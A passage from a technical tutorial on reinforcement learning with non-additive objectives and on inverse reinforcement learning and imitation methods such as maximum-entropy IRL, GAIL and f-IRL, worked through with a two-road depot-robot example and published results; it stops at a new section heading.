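Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2020) explain in *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* why non-additive objectives need a different method. Many reinforcement learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which says that the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. With a non-additive objective, states have no such value, because what one visit to a state contributes depends on all the other visits. Holding the reward fixed makes the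 equation apply again, but only for the current step.

They also avoid estimating the occupancy measure directly, because estimates of a distribution over many states converge slowly. To find the gradient, they look for the change $x$ in the parameters that most improves the objective after subtracting a penalty of $\tfrac{\delta}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2$, where $\delta$ is a small step size. The Fenchel conjugate rewrites the objective in terms of ordinary returns, which can be estimated from sample runs. This requires solving a small two-player game at every gradient step. *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2022) uses a simpler method, which keeps a running estimate of the occupancy measure and evaluates the derivative there.

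### Hidden convexity

Small steps downhill might end in a poor local minimum, because the objective is convex in the occupancy measure but usually not in the policy. Hazan and colleagues prove this lack of convexity for entropy with a six-state example. In a similar example, an agent turns left or right twice and ends in one of three places: LL leads to the first, LR and RL to the middle one, and RR to the last. One policy goes left with probability $1/3$, then always left after a left turn and left half the time after a right turn. Its mirror image swaps left and right. Both policies reach all three places equally often. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that reaches the places with probabilities $3/8$, $1/4$ and $3/8$, which is less even than either.

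Such a problem can still be safe for gradient methods. Fatkhullin, He and Hu (2024), in *Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity*, define hidden convexity as follows. The objective has the form $F(x) = H(c(x))$, where $H$ is convex on a convex set and $c$ is an invertible map onto that set with

$$\lVert c(x) - c(y)\rVert \ \ge\ \mu_c\,\lVert x - y\rVert$$

for some $\mu_c > 0$. Here $x$ is the policy, $c(x)$ is its occupancy measure, and $H$ is the function called $f$ above.

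The definition implies that every local minimum is a global minimum. If a policy $x$ is worse than the best policy $x^\star$ by an amount $g > 0$, then moving a small fraction $\alpha$ of the way from $c(x)$ to $c(x^\star)$ in the space of occupancy measures lowers the objective by at least $\alpha g$, by convexity. The policy with this new measure is at most $\alpha D/\mu_c$ from $x$, where $D$ is the distance between $c(x)$ and $c(x^\star)$. So there is always a better policy near $x$, and the objective falls at a rate of at least $\mu_c\, g/D$ per unit of distance.

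Without the condition on $\mu_c$, gradient descent can get stuck at a point that is not a minimum. Fatkhullin and colleagues give the example of minimising $\cos x$ between 0 and $2\pi$. The substitution $u = \cos(x/2)$ is invertible and turns the objective into the convex function $2u^2-1$, but it is flat at $x = 0$. Gradient descent that starts there never moves, although 0 is a maximum. The equivalent problem arises in reinforcement learning when the policy never visits a state. Changing the action probabilities in that state has no effect on the occupancy measure, so the gradient with respect to them is zero even if visiting the state would help. Starting some runs in every state removes this problem, if the designer can arrange it.

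Zhang and colleagues prove that their gradient method converges to the global optimum, with an error of order $1/t$ after $t$ steps, if the policy is a table with separate probabilities for every state. For a strongly convex objective, the error shrinks exponentially, as it did in the depot. Zahavy and colleagues object that this proof needs an exact solution of the small game at every step, while the practical algorithm solves it only approximately. Fatkhullin and colleagues allow noisy gradients and show that about $1/\varepsilon^3$ samples are enough for an error of $\varepsilon$, or about $1/\varepsilon$ in the strongly convex case.

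The constants in these rates can be very large. The noise term in the first bound grows as $1/\mu_c^4$, and $\mu_c$ is tiny when some states are rarely visited. Hidden convexity guarantees that a downhill path exists, but the path can be very long. Fatkhullin and colleagues cite a function with hidden convexity for which any method that always moves downhill, from one starting point, needs exponentially many steps in the number of variables to reduce the value by 75%.

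### Estimating the visits

All these methods compute the reward from the occupancy measure, which the designer usually has to estimate from sample runs. Hazan and colleagues bound the effect on Frank-Wolfe. After $T$ rounds with a constant step $\eta$, the error is at most

$$B e^{-\eta T} + 2\beta\varepsilon_0 + \varepsilon_1 + \eta\beta.$$

Here $\varepsilon_0$ is the largest error in any state's estimated share, $\varepsilon_1$ is how far each trained policy falls short of the best one, $\beta$ bounds how fast the gradient changes, and $B$ bounds the size of the objective and its gradient. The estimation errors don't build up from round to round. In the depot, a noisy count may make the designer train "always A" when "always B" was needed, but one wrong policy among a hundred shifts the mixture by only one percentage point. A consistent bias does more harm. If the count always overstates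 the share of A by 0.05, the mixture settles at 65%.

The number of samples is a bigger concern. If the cost player is given the true visits, the UCRL2 version needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples. Zahavy and colleagues note that estimating the visits afresh for each policy raises this to about $1/\varepsilon^3$, and they conjecture that reusing old data would bring it back down. In 2025, Moreno and colleagues proved a rate of $1/\varepsilon^2$ for small tabular problems.

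Tables are impractical when there are too many states to list. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) assumes that the designer has a short list of features $\phi(s,a)$ for every state-action pair and another, $\psi(s)$, for every state. The transition probabilities must have the form $\phi(s,a)^\top M\,\psi(s')$, where the matrix $M$ is unknown. The share of each state at one step then depends only on $M$ and the average features at the previous step. The algorithm estimates these few numbers instead of a share for every state, and adds a bonus for situations it has rarely seen.

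Lin and colleagues prove that about $1/\varepsilon^4$ runs are enough if each round uses only fresh data, and about $1/\varepsilon^2$ if the algorithm reuses old runs, apart from an error that depends on the class of policies. The guarantee is for a mixture of all the policies, not for the last one. They tested the method on an 11 × 11 grid with four rooms and an empty 9 × 9 grid, with runs of 40 steps and five random seeds. With 50,000 runs per method, reusing data gave better results on both tasks they compared, although they did not retune the fresh-data version for each batch size. In the main four-room tests, the features had 104 dimensions, one for each cell the agent could enter, so they were no more compact than a table. Other tests used between 16 and 64 dimensions. They built the features from the true transition probabilities, which a designer would not normally know.

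### Unbounded rewards from entropy

If the goal is to maximise state entropy, the reward for a state with share $d(s)$ is $-\ln d(s) - 1$. This reward grows without limit as the share approaches zero, so a state the agent has never visited has infinite reward. The curvature of the entropy is also infinite there, so the convergence proof for Frank-Wolfe no longer applies. Reverse KL divergence has the same problem.

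Hazan and colleagues replace $\ln d(s)$ in the entropy formula with $\ln(d(s)+\sigma)$ for a small $\sigma$. With $S$ states, this changes the entropy by at most $S\sigma$, and the reward for an unvisited state becomes $-\ln\sigma$. For 100 states and a permitted error of 0.1, they choose $\sigma = 0.00005$. An unvisited state then has a reward of 9.9, compared with 3.6 for a state with a 1% share.

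The remedy makes the guarantee very weak. A smaller $\sigma$ gives a more accurate entropy but a sharper curve. For the same 100 states, the theorem requires about 25 million rounds, each with a newly trained policy. For objectives that are naturally smooth, the number of rounds does not depend on the number of states. Lin and colleagues use a similar correction of $10^{-8}$ in their experiments, which makes their smoothness constant $10^8$. The bound for fresh data contains the fourth power of this constant, so the theorem does not explain why the experiments work.

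*Enhancing Diversity in Parallel Agents* (2025) speeds up Frank-Wolfe by running $N$ agents at once, and proves that convergence improves by a factor of $N$. The proof assumes that entropy is smooth, so it too needs a corrected version of entropy. It also needs reliable visit estimates and near-optimal policies in each round.

### Oscillation

Gradient methods avoid mixtures only if the policy itself converges. In the depot, a step size of 0.5 instead of 0.1 makes $p$ alternate forever between 1 and 0.4, although their average is exactly 0.7. A smaller step size stops the oscillation in this example.

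Constraints cause a more persistent oscillation. Suppose again that A gives a reward of 3, B gives 2, and the owner caps A at 70% of days. The usual method subtracts a penalty for each day on A and raises it while the robot exceeds the cap. Whenever the penalty crosses 1, the best policy switches between always A and always B. The average of these policies can converge, but the last policy keeps switching. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, point out that practitioners often deploy the last policy anyway, and that drawing one of the averaged policies at random is no safer because it may badly violate the constraint.

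Lu and colleagues add a squared penalty for breaking the constraint. This makes the objective curved, so its best policy can be random. In the depot, with a penalty weight of 10 and a starting price of zero, the robot maximises $2 + p - 5(p-0.7)^2$ for $p$ above 0.7, which gives $p = 0.8$. Their rule then raises the price to 0.5, and the next two policies have $p = 0.75$ and $p = 0.725$. The last policy approaches 0.7 from above. The subproblem at each price is itself non-additive, so they solve it with a policy gradient and a changing reward.

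They prove that the last policy converges, but the guarantee needs about $1/\varepsilon^6$ gradient evaluations. On a small cliff-walking grid, their method converged smoothly while a standard method oscillated. On simulated robot tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, it performed about as well as established methods, so there is only weak evidence that it improves on them in larger problems.

Training can also oscillate when the goal is uncertain. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* trains a policy for the worst objective in a given set, in case the designer specified the objective slightly wrong. One algorithm improves the policy while another searches for the objective on which the policy does worst. If the second search has several local optima, the two algorithms can cycle instead of converging. To prevent this, the paper's method penalises large moves away from the previous round's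 solution and looks one step ahead before each update. The theorems guarantee convergence only to a stationary point, where no small change helps, and in the harder case they also assume that the updates never point away from some solution.

The experiments in this work are small. One fine-tunes a 70-million-parameter language model to be helpful at a limited safety cost, and the other uses a synthetic problem with a table of states. The language-model objective is a weighted sum of two costs, so it is linear in the occupancy measure. This experiment therefore tests robustness to the choice of weights but not the ability to handle a non-additive goal.

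### Objectives that are not convex

Suppose the depot owner now wants the robot to use one road consistently and doesn't care which. We can minimise $-(p-0.5)^2$, a concave function that is lowest, at −0.25, when $p$ is 0 or 1. The game of Zahavy and colleagues still runs, but the conjugate replaces this function with the highest convex function that lies below it, which is the constant −0.25. Every policy then looks equally good, so the algorithm may return $p = 0.5$, the worst possible choice.

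The designer can at least detect this failure by comparing two bounds on the true optimum. The lower bound is the lowest value the policy player could reach against the average cost, and the upper bound is the value of $f$ at the returned average. In this example they are −0.25 and 0. If the bounds are close, the answer is good whether or not $f$ is convex. If they are far apart, the designer should try another method.

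Following the gradient of the original function works better here. The reward favours A from any starting point above 0.5 and B from any starting point below 0.5, so training ends at one of the two optima. In harder problems, training may end at a poor local optimum, so the designer has to try several starting points.

Milosevic and Scherf argue that this matters little with neural networks, because the map from a network's weights to its occupancy measure is already so irregular that even ordinary rewards lead only to local optima. Common methods such as PPO, which limit how far each update can change the policy, therefore need only the current gradient as their reward and work much as before. Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of each action and picks the highest, does not carry over directly because its equation describes the best policy for a fixed reward. They demonstrated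 their approach on a 5 × 5 grid, where two policies had to differ from each other while staying close to a given policy, so the argument still needs to be tested on large networks.

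## Matching an expert with inverse reinforcement learning

So far the depot owner has known the target shares and could compute a reward from them. Often the target is easier to demonstrate than to write down. Suppose the robot's designer has only a log of an experienced driver's routes, with road A taken on 70% of days. Inverse reinforcement learning uses such demonstrations to infer a reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal or likely, then trains a policy on that reward. The early methods assumed that the expert was pursuing a fixed reward, but in practice they match how often the expert does things, so they can reproduce behaviour that no fixed reward makes uniquely optimal.

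### Feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from the problem of teaching a car to drive. They could drive competently but could not say how much keeping a safe distance matters compared with staying in the right lane. They therefore assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights.

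A feature $\phi_i(s,a)$ is a number between 0 and 1, such as 1 when the car is in the right lane and 0 otherwise. With $k$ features, the reward is $r(s,a) = w\cdot\phi(s,a)$, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted totals of the features over a run, averaged over runs:

$$\Phi(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

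Because the reward is linear in the features, the expected return is $J(\pi) = w\cdot\Phi(\pi)$. Now suppose the designer finds a policy $\pi$ whose feature expectations are within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, $\Phi_E$. Then for every allowed $w$,

$$
\begin{aligned}
|J(\pi) - J(\pi_E)| &= |w\cdot(\Phi(\pi) - \Phi_E)| \\
&\le \lVert w\rVert_2\, \lVert \Phi(\pi) - \Phi_E\rVert_2 \\
&\le \varepsilon.
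\end{aligned}
$$

The second line follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The last holds because the length of $w$ cannot exceed the sum of its absolute entries, which is at most 1. A policy that matches the features does about as well as the expert whatever the expert's weights are, so the designer does not need to find them. If the true reward is only approximately a weighted sum of the features, the policy may lose an additional amount proportional to the largest approximation error.

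With one indicator feature for each state-action pair, $\Phi(\pi)$ is the occupancy measure divided by $1-\gamma$, so matching features means matching the whole occupancy measure. With fewer features, the policy has to match the expert only on the expected discounted feature totals that the designer chose.

Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm finds such a policy as follows:

1. Pick any policy and let $\bar\Phi$ be its feature expectations.
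2. Set the weights to $w = \Phi_E - \bar\Phi$, so that whatever the learner does too little of earns more. Stop if the length of $w$ is at most $\varepsilon$.
3. Train a policy that maximises the reward $w\cdot\phi$, and compute its feature expectations.
4. Draw a line from $\bar\Phi$ to the new policy's feature expectations, and move $\bar\Phi$ to the point on it closest to $\Phi_E$. Return to step 2.

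This is the Frank-Wolfe method for squared distance, with the best step size in each round. Its output is again a mixture policy. In the depot example, with the features "took A" and "took B" rescaled to shares, the expert is at $(0.7, 0.3)$. If the first policy always takes A, the first weights are $(-0.3, 0.3)$ and the next policy always takes B. The line between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ passes through the expert's point, so the algorithm stops with a mixture that picks a road at the start and keeps to it.

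Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than $k/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)$. They also bound the number of demonstrations. With 15 features, a permitted error of 10% of the largest possible return and 95% confidence, the bound is about 19,000, but their experiment shows that far fewer can be enough.

In that experiment, the learner's car drove on a simulated motorway at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other cars. It could steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. The 15 features recorded the car's lateral position and its distance from the nearest car in its lane. One of the experimenters demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. For each style, the algorithm ran for 30 rounds, and the experimenters then picked one of the resulting policies by inspection.

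The learned drivers looked like their demonstrators in all five cases. In the "nice" style, the demonstrator avoided collisions and spent 59.8% of the time in the right lane, compared with 60.4% for the learned driver. In the "nasty" style, which meant hitting as many cars as possible, the collision feature averaged 0.117 for the demonstrator and 0.133 for the learned driver. But this demonstrator spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, and the learned driver only 32%. Part of this gap may come from choosing a single policy, since only the mixture is guaranteed to match the features.

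A single policy can still be enough if the expert has a fixed reward. The expert's feature expectations are then close to an average of the found policies' feature expectations, so at least one of these policies earns nearly as much as the expert. This doesn't help the depot owner, who wants the split itself.

### Many rewards and many policies fit

Demonstrations do not determine the reward, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Many of these rewards are not trivial. For example, adding $\gamma g(s') - g(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$, where $g$ is any function of the state, does not change the best policy. Along a run, these additions cancel except for a term that depends only on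 the starting state.

Feature expectations don't determine the policy either. Over ten days, the robot with a fixed timetable, the daily tosser and the one-toss robot all average seven days on road A. If the designer records only the average number of days on each road, all three match the driver exactly. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm returns the one-toss robot because of how it builds its answer, but nothing in the log supports that choice over the other two.

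### The maximum-entropy answer

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolve both ambiguities with the maximum entropy principle from statistics. Among all distributions over trajectories that match the expert's features, they choose the one with the highest entropy, because any other would favour some trajectories over others in ways that the features do not justify.

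Suppose first that actions have certain outcomes. Let $\phi(\tau)$ be the total of the features along trajectory $\tau$, and let $\tilde\phi$ be its average over the demonstrations. The problem is to maximise

$$-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\ln P(\tau) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_\tau P(\tau)\,\phi(\tau) = \tilde\phi \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_\tau P(\tau) = 1.$$

We attach a multiplier $\theta_i$ to each feature constraint and a multiplier $\lambda$ to the last constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to each $P(\tau)$ to zero gives

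$$-\ln P(\tau) - 1 + \theta\cdot\phi(\tau) + \lambda = 0,
\qquad\text{so}\qquad
P(\tau) = \frac{e^{\theta\cdot\phi(\tau)}}{Z(\theta)}.$$

Here $Z(\theta)$ is the sum of $e^{\theta\cdot\phi(\tau)}$ over all trajectories, which makes the probabilities add to 1. The multipliers $\theta$ are now reward weights, because $\theta\cdot\phi(\tau)$ is the total reward of a trajectory. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely.

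It remains to find the weights. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is

$$L(\theta) = \theta\cdot\tilde\phi - \ln Z(\theta),$$

and its gradient is

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde\phi - \sum_\tau P(\tau)\,\phi(\tau).$$

The gradient is the expert's feature counts minus the model's, so a feature's weight goes up if the expert uses it more than the model does. The function $L$ is concave, so gradient ascent finds the maximum, where the two sets of counts are equal and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies. Maximising $L$ is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the demonstrations to the model over whole trajectories.

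Listing every trajectory is impossible in large problems, so Ziebart and colleagues use two passes. The backward pass starts at the end of the trajectory and computes, for each state and action, the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all paths that can follow. Dividing an action's sum by the total for its state gives the action's probability. The forward pass then uses these probabilities, beginning at the starting state, to compute the expected number of visits to each state, which gives the model's feature counts.

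In the depot, the probability of a ten-day run with $n$ days on A is proportional to $e^{n\theta_A + (10-n)\theta_B}$. This factorises into ten independent days, on each of which the robot takes A with probability

$$p = \frac{e^{\theta_A}}{e^{\theta_A} + e^{\theta_B}}.$$

To match the driver, the probability of A must equal 0.7, so the inferred reward advantage of A is $\theta_A - \theta_B = \ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. If we start from equal weights and add the gradient for A at each step, the advantage rises from 0 to 0.20, 0.35 and 0.46, approaching 0.85.

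The inferred reward reproduces the driver's behaviour only if entropy stays in the objective. If the designer passes the reward to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, the return is $0.85p$ plus a constant, and the robot takes A every day. With the entropy of the choice added, the objective is $0.85p + H(p)$, which has its maximum of 1.20 at $p = 0.7$, compared with 0.85 at $p = 1$. A fixed reward alone still cannot express the 70:30 goal, since the action entropy makes the objective non-additive. If the designer keeps the same reward but halves the weight on entropy, the robot takes A on 84% of days instead of 70%.

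Among the three ten-day robots, the principle also selects the one that tosses a coin daily, because its trajectory distribution has the highest entropy. The entropy is 6.1 for that robot, 0.61 for the one that tosses once and zero for the one with a timetable. If the real driver took A on exactly seven days in every ten, the selected robot matches the driver's average but gets the number of days wrong in most individual runs. A designer who suspects this can add a feature for "exactly seven days on A", but the method does not find such features itself.

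### When outcomes are random

The derivation treats the whole trajectory as a choice, but an agent controls only its actions. When transitions are random, Ziebart and colleagues multiply the exponential of each trajectory's reward by the probability of its transitions. They present this as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour.

The approximation favours gambles. Suppose road A is clear on half the days, giving a reward of 2, and blocked on the other half, giving −2, while road B always gives 0. Both roads have an expected reward of 0, but the backward pass weights A by the average of $e^2$ and $e^{-2}$, which is 3.76, and B by $e^0 = 1$. The model therefore takes A on 79% of days, as if the robot could influence which days are clear.

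The correction is to count only the randomness in the agent's own choices. *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2009) extends the approach to random dynamics, and later work settled on causal entropy, which in the discounted setting is

$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big(-\ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

The best policy for reward plus causal entropy satisfies

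$$
\begin{aligned}
Q(s,a) &= r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'), \\
V(s) &= \ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \\
\pi(a\mid s) &= e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line averages over outcomes before any exponential is taken. In the example, this gives both roads a value of zero, not counting what follows, and the robot takes each road half the time.

### Predicting taxi routes

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS traces they collected from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. Their road network had over 300,000 segments as states and 900,000 turns as actions. The outcome of each turn was certain, so the problem of random transitions did not arise. Each route had 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. After removing trips that were short, circular or noisy, they trained on 20% of the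 rest and tested on the other 7,403. Each method had to predict a trip's route from only its start and destination.

| Method | Average share of distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct | Average log-probability of the true route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Probabilities set at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
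| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

The gains in predicted distance are modest but statistically significant. The last column is a better measure of how well each model matches a distribution, because the other columns use only the model's single most likely route. The difference of 1.06 in the last column means that the maximum-entropy model gave the true route about 2.9 times as much probability on a typical trip.

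The junction-based method divides probability at each junction according to the best route available after each turn. Suppose three routes are equally good, and two of them start along the same street. This method gives 50% to the route that starts on a different street and 25% to each of the others, while the maximum-entropy model gives a third to each. The uneven split is a fault for someone who wants to keep several good routes in use, because it depends only on where the map branches.

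### A classifier as the reward

These methods must solve a reinforcement learning problem each time they update the reward, and they need hand-chosen features. Ho and Ermon (2016) removed both requirements in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* by working out what the whole procedure achieves.

Suppose we look for the occupancy measure $d$ with the highest causal entropy, subject to $d(s,a) = d_E(s,a)$ for every pair, where $d_E$ is the expert's measure. If we attach a price $c(s,a)$ to each constraint, the problem becomes

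$$\max_c \min_d\ \Big[-H(d) + \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,\big(d(s,a) - d_E(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

This is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, with $c$ as a cost, or negative reward. The inner minimization finds the best policy for a given cost, and the outer maximization finds a cost under which the expert does well compared with that policy. The inferred costs are therefore the Lagrange multipliers on the constraints that match the policy's occupancy measure to the expert's. In the depot, A's cost is 0.85 lower than B's, the same advantage as before. Because causal entropy is strictly concave in the occupancy measure, training on the right costs gives the expert's measure as the unique solution.

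Exact matching is a bad idea with limited data. Most state-action pairs in a large problem never appear in the demonstrations, and exact matching would forbid the learner from visiting them. Ho and Ermon therefore add a penalty $\psi(c)$ that keeps the costs under control. They prove that inferring a cost and then training on it gives the policy that minimises

$$-H(\pi) + \psi^*(d_\pi - d_E),$$

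where $\psi^*$ is the Fenchel conjugate of the penalty. Each penalty thus corresponds to a measure of mismatch. A constant penalty demands an exact match, and limiting costs to weighted sums of features gives apprenticeship learning. Ho and Ermon choose a penalty that gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which a classifier can estimate. Their algorithm, known as GAIL, repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and collect state-action pairs.
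2. Train the classifier for one step to tell these pairs from the expert's. Let $c$ now stand for its estimated probability that a pair came from the expert.
3. Improve the policy for one small step, with $-\ln(1-c)$ as the reward.

If the depot robot takes A on 90% of days, an ideal classifier gives $c = 0.7/1.6 \approx 0.44$ for A and $0.3/0.4 = 0.75$ for B. The rewards are 0.58 and 1.39, so the robot shifts towards B. Once it takes A on 70% of days, both rewards are 0.69 and it has no incentive to shift further. The final reward is useless for training a new robot because it gives every split the same score.

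Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. They trained an expert on each task's true reward, recorded demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each, and compared GAIL with plain copying and two feature-based methods. The hardest task was controlling a humanoid with 376 measurements and 17 joint controls. With 80 demonstrations, copying scored 1,397, the feature-based methods about 5,100 and GAIL 10,201, while the expert scored 9,575. Unlike copying, however, GAIL had to practise in the simulator, and it took 75 million steps on this task.

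### Other divergences

Ghasemipour and colleagues generalised GAIL in a method called f-MAX. It relies on the fact that a large family of measures, the $f$-divergences, all have the form

$$D_f = \max_T\ \big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[T(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[f^*(T(s,a))]\big).$$

A neural network represents $T$ and is trained to maximize the bracketed expression, and the policy uses $f^*(T)$ as its reward. For the KL divergence from policy to expert, this reward is $\ln(d_E/d)$ plus a constant. Ghasemipour and colleagues show that an earlier method, AIRL, uses the same reward. They found that f-MAX could not handle the KL divergence from expert to policy, so they built a separate method for it, FAIRL.

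The table gives all three rewards for a depot robot that takes A on 90% of days, with an ideal classifier.

| Method | Reward | Day on A | Day on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | $\ln\big((d+d_E)/d\big)$ | 0.58 | 1.39 |
| AIRL | $\ln(d_E/d)$ | −0.25 | 1.10 |
| FAIRL | $(d_E/d)\,\ln(d/d_E)$ | 0.20 | −3.30 |

The FAIRL reward in the last row is higher for A, which the robot already overuses, so a small policy step moves the robot further from 70%. The average of this reward under the current policy does equal minus the KL divergence from expert to policy. But the reward changes with the policy, so a step that treats it as fixed can go the wrong way. A reward of $d_E/d$, which is 0.78 for A and 3 for B, moves the robot in the right direction.

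FAIRL still did well in the locomotion tests described earlier, where the classifier is never ideal. On the Walker task, Ghasemipour and colleagues trained each method on 4, 16 and 32 demonstrations. Copying scored 1,804, 656 and 726, AIRL scored 3,979, 4,499 and 4,433, and FAIRL scored 4,297, 4,824 and 4,807. DAgger, which can ask the expert what to do in any state the learner reaches, scored 4,874. Given the problem in the depot, FAIRL's success is only weak evidence about what minimising that direction of KL would do.

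These scores come from policies that always take their most probable action. A depot robot that had learned the 70:30 split perfectly would take A every day under this rule, so the scores show that the policies walk well but not that they match the expert's distribution. AIRL's score on the Hopper task with 32 demonstrations fell from 3,425 to 2,524 when actions were sampled from the policy instead.

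### A reward that can be reused

Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, wanted the flexibility of f-MAX together with a reward that stays useful after training. Their method keeps an explicit reward $r_\theta(s)$ and trains a policy on it with an entropy bonus of weight $\alpha$. It then adjusts the reward to reduce the divergence between the expert's state distribution and the policy's. The gradient for runs of $T$ steps is

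$$\nabla_\theta D_f = \frac{1}{\alpha T}\,\mathrm{cov}\Big(\sum_t h\Big(\frac{d_E(s_t)}{d(s_t)}\Big),\ \sum_t \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t)\Big),$$

where the covariance is over the policy's own trajectories and $h$ depends on the divergence. For KL from expert to policy, $h(u) = -u$. Gradient descent then raises the reward of trajectories through states that the expert visits more than the learner does. For a single trip in the depot, with the two roads treated as states and $\alpha = 1$, the formula reduces to the learner's share of A minus the expert's. This is the maximum-entropy update again. The derivation uses the same trajectory formula as Ziebart and colleagues' approximation, so it is exact only when outcomes are certain.

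Ni and colleagues tested whether learned rewards could be reused. They learned each reward from one demonstration, then trained new policies on it from scratch. On the four-legged Ant task, the new policies earned 82% of the expert's return with f-IRL's reward and 79% with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning's. On HalfCheetah, they earned 102% and 96%, compared with −3% for AIRL's reward.

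### Imitation from states alone

A video of an expert does not show the expert's motor commands. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, adapted GAIL to this case by giving the classifier pairs of successive states, $(s, s')$, instead of states and actions. They prove that the method matches the expert's distribution over transitions. They accept that several policies may share that distribution, because the aim is to have the same effect on the world as the expert. They report results comparable to those of methods that use the expert's actions, both from measured states and from raw images. The method cannot work in the basic depot because every transition there is the same, so an ideal classifier returns 0.5 for every pair.

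f-IRL needs even less, since it matches single states. Ni and colleagues compared it with other methods on four walking tasks, with classifiers and rewards that saw only states, and averaged three training runs for each. The results for Ant, as fractions of the expert's return, were as follows:

| Method | 1 demonstration | 4 demonstrations | 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
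| Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| f-MAX, KL from policy to expert | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| AIRL | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| f-IRL, KL from expert to policy | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

On the other three tasks, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an older method, did about as well as f-IRL with a properly trained policy. The clear advantage of f-IRL is limited to one task with few demonstrations.

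All the methods described so far date from 2004 to 2020, and later work has kept their basic formulation. *Matching Multiple Experts*, from February 2026, starts from Ho and Ermon's combination of Jensen–Shannon divergence and causal entropy, and studies how easily opponents can exploit imitators when several agents interact. The bigger changes concern the data. In their 2025 survey, Burnwal and colleagues found that recent state-only methods no longer fit the older classification, so they sort these methods by who the expert is, the viewpoint of the demonstrations, and whether the learner can practise or has only recorded data. They also describe a family of methods called DICE, which first optimise the distribution of visits and then train a policy to produce it, much as hidden convexity suggests.

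### Where imitation fails

Classifier-based training is often unstable. Ni and colleagues found f-MAX extremely sensitive to its settings, and could not get AIRL to work even after extensive tuning. Yet Ghasemipour and colleagues got good results with AIRL on the same kinds of robot. Some of this conflict arises because the two groups used the name AIRL for different algorithms. Ghasemipour and colleagues tested a version that learns only a policy, which Ni and colleagues list as f-MAX, while the version that failed also has to recover a reward. The two groups also disagree about the theory. Ni and colleagues argue that the original AIRL compares whole trajectories and approximates KL from expert to policy with biased weights, so it does not minimise KL from policy to expert.

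f-IRL has a related difficulty. When the learner's behaviour is far from the expert's, its own trajectories contain little information about how to improve. For complex robots, Ni and colleagues therefore compute the gradient on a half-and-half mixture of the learner's and the expert's trajectories, which biases it until the two agree.

With few demonstrations, training against a classifier, as GAIL does, can produce a policy worse than random actions. On Reacher, where a two-joint arm moves to a target, random actions score −43 and the expert −4. With four demonstrations, copying scored −11 and GAIL −67. A small causal-entropy bonus raised GAIL's score to −32, still far below copying. With 18 demonstrations and the same bonus, GAIL scored −5.7 and copying −4.8. Ho and Ermon used no entropy bonus on the other tasks.

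A maximum-entropy model can also be inaccurate when the sample is small. If the depot log covers ten days and shows six on A, the inferred advantage is 0.41 instead of 0.85. If all ten days are on A, which happens in about 3% of such logs, the advantage grows without limit and the robot never takes B. Ziebart and colleagues use a training method that favours small weights, which keeps the advantage finite but pulls the answer towards an even split.

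The expert and learner may also have different bodies. Burnwal and colleagues give the example of a robot with a low speed limit imitating a fast one. It cannot reproduce the fast robot's transitions, but it may be able to visit the same places in similar proportions. Even two robots of the same model can differ because of wear, battery charge, load or a slippery floor.

A learned reward can also help when the agent's body changes. Ni and colleagues recorded a healthy simulated ant running forward, then disabled and shrank two of its legs. The policy that GAIL had learned from the healthy ant scored −30 in the damaged body. New policies trained in that body scored 130 with AIRL's reward, 141 with f-IRL's, 146 with the maximum-entropy reward and 316 with the true reward. The learned rewards transferred better than the GAIL policy, but policies trained on them earned less than half the return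 of the policy trained on the true reward.

### When the expert has a non-additive goal

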